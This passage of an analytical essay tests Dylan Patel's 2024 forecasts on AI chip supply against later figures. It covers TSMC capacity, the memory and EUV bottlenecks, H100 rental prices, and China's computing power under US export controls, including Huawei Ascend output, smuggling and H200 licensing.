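Based on these figures, Patel was also partly right that Apple would lose its top position at TSMC. Nvidia had overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer by March 2026, and AMD was launching N2 chips at about the same time as Apple. But Apple was still first by volume on the newest node. Patel expects AI chips to take the lead in volume with A16, a variant of N2.

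It is too early to judge Patel's guess that AI would use 60 to 80% of TSMC's newest nodes by 2028. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to have about 70% of N3 capacity in 2027, but N3 will no longer be the newest node by then. If Apple still has nearly half of N2 that year, AI will have less than 60%, and its share would have to rise quickly in 2028 to reach his range. These estimates all come from Patel's own firm, so they are better evidence of what he now expects than of whether his guess was right.

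### Which shortage came first

In 2024 Patel expected data centers and power to limit growth in 2025 and much of 2026, and chip factories to become the limit in 2026 and 2027. He said supplies of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the chip, were also tight.

That order was right. By March 2026 he thought chips were the main constraint again, because a company can put up a data center in under a year but needs two or three years to build a fab. Google agreed to sell a million of its own AI chips to Anthropic, then asked TSMC for more N3 wafers. By Patel's account, TSMC was sold out and could add only 5 to 10% for 2026. But data centers are still in short supply. In October Microsoft cut its capex plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

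The worst shortage was in memory, and it developed much as Jon Y's argument would suggest. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for several years. High-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so AI demand quickly used up the existing capacity. By March 2026, memory prices had roughly tripled, and about 30% of the hyperscalers' capex for the year was going to memory. The makers began building only after prices rose, and Patel does not expect significant new fabs until late 2027 or 2028. For now, AI gets its extra memory because consumers buy fewer devices. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales would fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 as higher memory prices made phones more expensive.

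TSMC was cautious too, though less so. It spent about $30 billion a year on capex in 2023 and 2024 and about $40 billion in 2025, then planned $52 to 56 billion for 2026. Patel was right that investors would not wait for revenue, and Jon Y was right that much of the chip industry would. But that caution caused a shortage rather than stalling the build-out as Jon Y had expected, and the companies with the most money bought the available supply.

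### The machines behind the chips

Patel revised his forecast most for the end of the decade. In 2024 he thought the fabs then planned or under construction were enough for a training run of 1e30 FLOP, though he said AI companies would have to keep convincing the chip industry to expand. By March 2026 he was saying the industry could not possibly make enough chips for everyone, and that by 2028 or 2029 the limit would be ASML's output of EUV machines.

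He worked this out from the wafers in a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. A gigawatt of IT power takes 55,000 N3 wafers, and at 20 EUV exposures each that makes 1.1 million. Adding 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers brings the total to about 2 million. One machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it can make

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures.

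Making a gigawatt of AI chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of them, and ASML could build about 70 more in 2026 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

ASML can't easily build machines faster. Each one contains about 18 very precise mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, which probably has fewer than a thousand people able to make them. But the 200 GW ceiling is well above the 90 to 100 GW that Patel, in the later interview, expected the world to add in 2029. That would occupy a little over half of the machines then in use, so EUV would be the limit only if phones, computers and other products kept most of the rest. By the time of that interview, he was also stressing scarce capital, higher interest rates and political opposition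 to data centers. His estimate of what ASML can build looks sound, but his later figures make it less certain that EUV will be what limits growth.

### The rental price of an H100

Patel was wrong about one price, the hourly rate for renting an H100. In 2024 he said that customers had paid $3 to $4 an hour the year before and could now get a six-month deal for $2.15 or less. Owning the chip cost about $1.40 an hour, or $1.70 with the cost of capital, so he saw room for further cuts and said the cost of computing would "continue to tank."

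By March 2026 rents had risen again, and some AI companies had signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40. Patel described two ways to value an old chip. If Nvidia could supply unlimited new ones, an H100 would have to compete with them on performance per dollar, and its rent would fall to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. In a shortage, the rent depends on what a customer can earn with the chip. Newer models were better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so the same H100 could produce more output, and that output was worth more.

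He concluded that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. It may be able to earn more, but his own figures don't show a higher rent, since $2.40 is below the $3 to $4 he gave for 2023. The longer contracts explain some of the gap. He was also right that the cost of a given level of AI performance would keep falling, because models became more efficient even as hardware rents rose.

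Newer chips have also become more expensive to rent. At 1,400 watts per H100, a rent of $2.40 an hour comes to about $15 million per megawatt a year, the top of the normal range Patel gave later in 2026. By then, SpaceX was charging Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year.

These prices matter to lenders because a chip that holds its value is better security for a loan. The investor Michael Burry had argued that GPUs would have a useful economic life of three years or less, while Patel's cost estimates assume five. So far, because of the shortage, Patel's assumption has held up better. If new fabs end the shortage before borrowers have repaid their loans, rents could still fall toward the $0.70 he calculated, half of what he thinks an H100 costs to own.

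## What happened to China's computing power under export controls?

Patel forecast that China could match any single American lab in 2025 and 2026 if its government pooled the country's AI chips, which it never did. China had enough chips for one training run on the American scale, but OpenAI and Anthropic will each probably end 2026 with more computing power than all of mainland China.

The US began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules limited how fast a chip could calculate and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia got around them by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100. A year later the government tightened the limit on calculation speed, and Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the peak performance of an H100. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, so it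 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, but it is much worse at training new ones.

### The chips China had in 2024

Patel said that more than a million H20s a year were entering China legally, which was about right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count from spring 2026, estimates that Chinese customers bought 1.5 million before sales stopped in April 2025.

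He also said that the number of chips anyone could smuggle was "quite small". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. Smugglers mostly carried H100s and H200s, so those 140,000 chips had almost as much computing power as a million H20s, which equal only 150,000 H100s. Smuggling then grew in 2025, when the median estimate was 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same model gave 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The estimate is not very firm, since one criminal case raised it by 30%.

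Patel's figure of 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, an AI chip made by the Chinese company Huawei, was probably too high for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 600,000 of them by March 2026, along with 907,000 of the newer 910C. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and more in early 2026, which leaves well under 700,000 of the two models combined for 2024.

He thought the controls on chips were working "quite effectively" but the controls on chipmaking machines were not, since China was providing about 48% of ASML's revenue. By March 2026 Patel was saying the vast majority of ASML's revenue came from outside China. The earlier sales still mattered, because all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production ran on ASML machines. These were deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, and ASML has sold China no EUV machines.

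### What limited Huawei

Patel said that in 2025 China would have "more than a million" Huawei Ascend chips. He was right if he meant the total in the country, but about 25% too high if he meant a year's production, which Epoch AI estimates was 800,000. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship.

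China's factory capacity alone seemed to allow far more chips. Patel estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, with 50 to 80 good chips on each. At that rate, SMIC could have made at least 15 million AI chips a year if it had used every wafer for them, but Patel said most of the wafers went to phones. His estimate was also too generous about yield, the share of chips that work, because a wafer has room for only about 80 pieces of silicon as large as the ones in a 910C. Each 910C needs two.

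Jon Y attributed low yields to the number of steps in chipmaking. If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 98 or 99% of the time, he said, only about 40% of the chips will work. In fact, almost none would. A 40% yield requires about 99.9% success at every step, so the problem is even harder than he suggested. Larger chips have lower yields because each has more area in which a defect can fall. If half of all 400 mm² pieces work, only about a third of 665 mm² pieces will. This is probably why Huawei switched from 665 mm² pieces in the 910C to 400 mm² pieces in its successor, the Ascend 950.

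Memory turned out to be the tighter limit. A teardown of the 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that TSMC made the silicon for customers it did not realize were acting for Huawei. Huawei stockpiled both parts in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips forecast for 2026, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

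Patel also said SMIC was building 5 nm capacity in Beijing while telling the US government and ASML that the machines were for 28 nm. He thought this was easy because American rules covered particular SMIC sites instead of the whole company. SMIC has since improved its manufacturing, but its best process in mass production, which Epoch AI classes as 7 nm, fits only half as many transistors per square millimeter as TSMC's N3. SMIC's next process will increase that density by about 20%. SMIC has therefore moved toward 5 nm more slowly than Patel implied, though his claim about Beijing is harder to check.

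### ByteDance in Malaysia

Patel's last outright forecast was that Malaysia would have more than a gigawatt of data centers in 2025, mostly for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Chinese companies may use chips abroad that they could not legally import, and ChinaTalk found that this was probably their largest source of computing power.

| Where the chips came from | H100-equivalents, early 2026 | 90% range |
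|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The largest item in the remote total is a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The remote total covers every country, and a million H100-equivalents need only 0.9 to 1.4 GW, depending on the age of the chips, so ByteDance could hardly have been using most of a gigawatt in Malaysia alone by the end of 2025. Patel was right about the place and the company. His figure may be right for the capacity of the buildings, but it was probably too high for the chips running in them.

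### If the state had pooled the chips

Patel said that a centralized China could train a model with 1e27 FLOP by 2026 and have one of 1e28 in the works. His own figures for 2024 give a first check. An H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Patel gave the 910B about 400 trillion. ChinaTalk's conversion confirms the first figure and puts the second nearer 330 trillion. With Patel's numbers, a million H20s and 600,000 910Bs have a combined peak of

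1,000,000 × 148e12 + 600,000 × 400e12 ≈ 3.9e20 operations per second.

At 40% of that peak, they would reach 1e27 FLOP in about 75 days and 1e28 FLOP in about two years. With the lower figure for the 910B, the times would be 83 days and 2.3 years.

This calculation leaves out most of what makes training hard, including the network. The two kinds of chip also run different software and work at different speeds, so engineers would have to divide the work unequally to keep the faster ones busy. With 1.6 million chips, some would always be failing. The chips' owners were also using them to serve customers. Jon Y added that a single national project might end up under a bureaucrat concerned mainly with politics, and that it would give saboteurs one target. Patel agreed that centralizing could slow research because fewer teams would be trying different ideas.

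By early 2026 the pool would have been larger. Patel had said that foreign chips alone would be enough, and the foreign chips in China, legal and smuggled, came to about 910,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their peak, they could deliver 1e27 FLOP in 32 days and 1e28 in less than 11 months. That supports his forecast, but half of the total was smuggled, and he had thought smuggling was small.

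China's foreign chips nearly equaled the roughly one million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025. But Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than 5 GW each by the end of 2026. With chips like those at the largest American sites, 5 GW would be four to six million H100-equivalents. Mainland China had about 1.8 million in the spring, including Chinese-made chips.

Patel's forecast looks better when the comparison is limited to one training run. He says Anthropic used less than 200 MW for about two months in the main training run of its Mythos model. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, that comes to at most about 5e26 FLOP at 16-bit precision. American labs have used most of their computing power for research and serving customers, so China could have matched this run even in 2026 if it had pooled its computing power.

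No Chinese company is known to have trained on close to the whole pool. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If each accelerator was as fast as a 910C, 100 days of training at 40% of peak would give about 1.3e26 FLOP, an eighth of what Patel thought possible. According to Patel, the leading Chinese labs had 100 to 200 MW each in 2026, except ByteDance, which had considerably more.

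His suggestion that China might reach 1e30 FLOP first now looks very unlikely. He expects China to have 30 GW of AI computing or less in 2028. With chips no more efficient than Huawei's current ones, 30 GW would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, a twentieth of what a 100-day run of 1e30 FLOP requires.

### First Washington refused to sell, then Beijing refused to buy

In April 2025 the US stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

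Later that year President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has about the same peak performance as an H100 and more than six times that of an H20. Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has judged applications case by case. Sellers must show that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyers screen their own users. The chips must also pass through the US for independent testing, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the department's export-control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

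Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips. By May the department had approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

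By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips, and it planned to let in fewer than 200,000 H200s for training, according to a July report. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

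Nvidia's accounts make the figure of 600,000 hard to believe. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be 60,000 to 70,000 chips at the server prices of a year earlier, which were roughly $35,000 to $40,000 per chip. Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not say why, or whether sales would resume.

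Chinese companies clearly wanted more computing power. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export controls allow.

### Power, and the hidden gigawatt

Patel said that China had no difficulty supplying power and could build a gigawatt data center in six months, for example near the Three Gorges Dam. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that its four AI-equipped buildings could support up to 286 MW of IT power. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove. To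 tell which buildings were running, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored smears that moving fans leave in the images.

Three buildings were in use, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together, the chips had the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Colossus 2's. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation.

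Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the three buildings' IT power at 170 MW, after allowing for empty racks. That is about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. Huawei has enough electricity to use two and a half times as much for the same computing, so Patel was right that chips would limit China before power did. But construction was slower than he suggested. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, opened the first 42 MW building 20 months later, and had the third running by August 2026. A shortage of chips may explain some of this, since there is little reason to finish a building before there are chips to put in it.

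Larger sites are coming. Epoch AI projects that a campus run by the company VNET in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, will grow from 221 MW around the end of 2026 to 700 MW about a year later. Forkast reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, is planning a 1 GW data center in the same area.

Patel also doubted that outsiders would notice a gigawatt site in China. He said the government could close a 5 GW aluminum plant, put AI chips there and make the aluminum elsewhere. The Horinger site is weak evidence against his view because Huawei and local officials had announced it, and researchers knew where to look. Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide was at sites nobody had identified, according to TechSpot.

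The chips for a gigawatt site would be harder to hide than the building. At Horinger's efficiency, the site would need about 620,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than two-thirds of all those Huawei had sold by March 2026. A site using smuggled Nvidia chips would need more than twice the median estimate of everything smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That is within the estimate's 90% range, so nobody can rule it out, but the site would need nearly all the smuggled chips in the country.

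### Did the controls work?

In 2024 Patel wanted the controls to be either complete or much looser. He compared chipmaking to a jigsaw puzzle from which the US took a piece or two each year. Each time, he said, China learned to make the missing piece, and Chinese suppliers gained customers they would not otherwise have had. He also thought the rules were backwards. He said the US had to sell China better chips than China could make to keep it from developing its own, but the rules let China buy machines that could already make better chips than the H20.

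The 910B is more than twice as fast as an H20, and the 910C is about five times as fast. But TSMC made much of the silicon in the 910C, so the chip is better evidence of how Huawei evaded the controls on TSMC than of what Chinese factories could do with imported machines. The H200 later tested Patel's advice to sell something better, and Beijing turned most of the chips away. He could reply that the offer came too late, after years of restrictions had convinced China that it needed its own industry.

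Jon Y doubted that anything could stop China's chip industry. "Success means they stop," he said. "They're not stopping." By that standard, the controls have failed. China has begun making its own high-bandwidth memory, and Patel expects it to have fully domestic DUV machines and only a few working EUV machines by 2030.

The case for the controls rests on a different aim, keeping China's computing power behind. Patel estimated in 2026 that China had added 30 to 35% of the world's new computing power in 2022 and was now adding less than 10%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since they have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, which suggests there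 was demand for that many.

The controls don't explain the whole gap. Patel pointed out that American investors are more willing to risk money on startups, and China's share would have fallen anyway as American spending soared. Beijing's own limits on imports also held China back in 2026. Still, Chinese companies were paying triple for H200s, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Without the controls, they would probably have bought more Western chips, at least until 2025.

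The effect on AI models is much less clear. Patel said in 2026 that Chinese labs were not far behind, given how little computing power they had, and that the difference did not yet matter much. He expected it to matter more once AI did more of the research and labs could use more of their computing power to train a single model. But he thought China could add 50 GW in 2029, equivalent to perhaps 20 GW of American chips. If AI advances quickly, the controls will have held China back when computing power mattered most. If progress takes another decade, he expects China's chip industry to have largely caught up.
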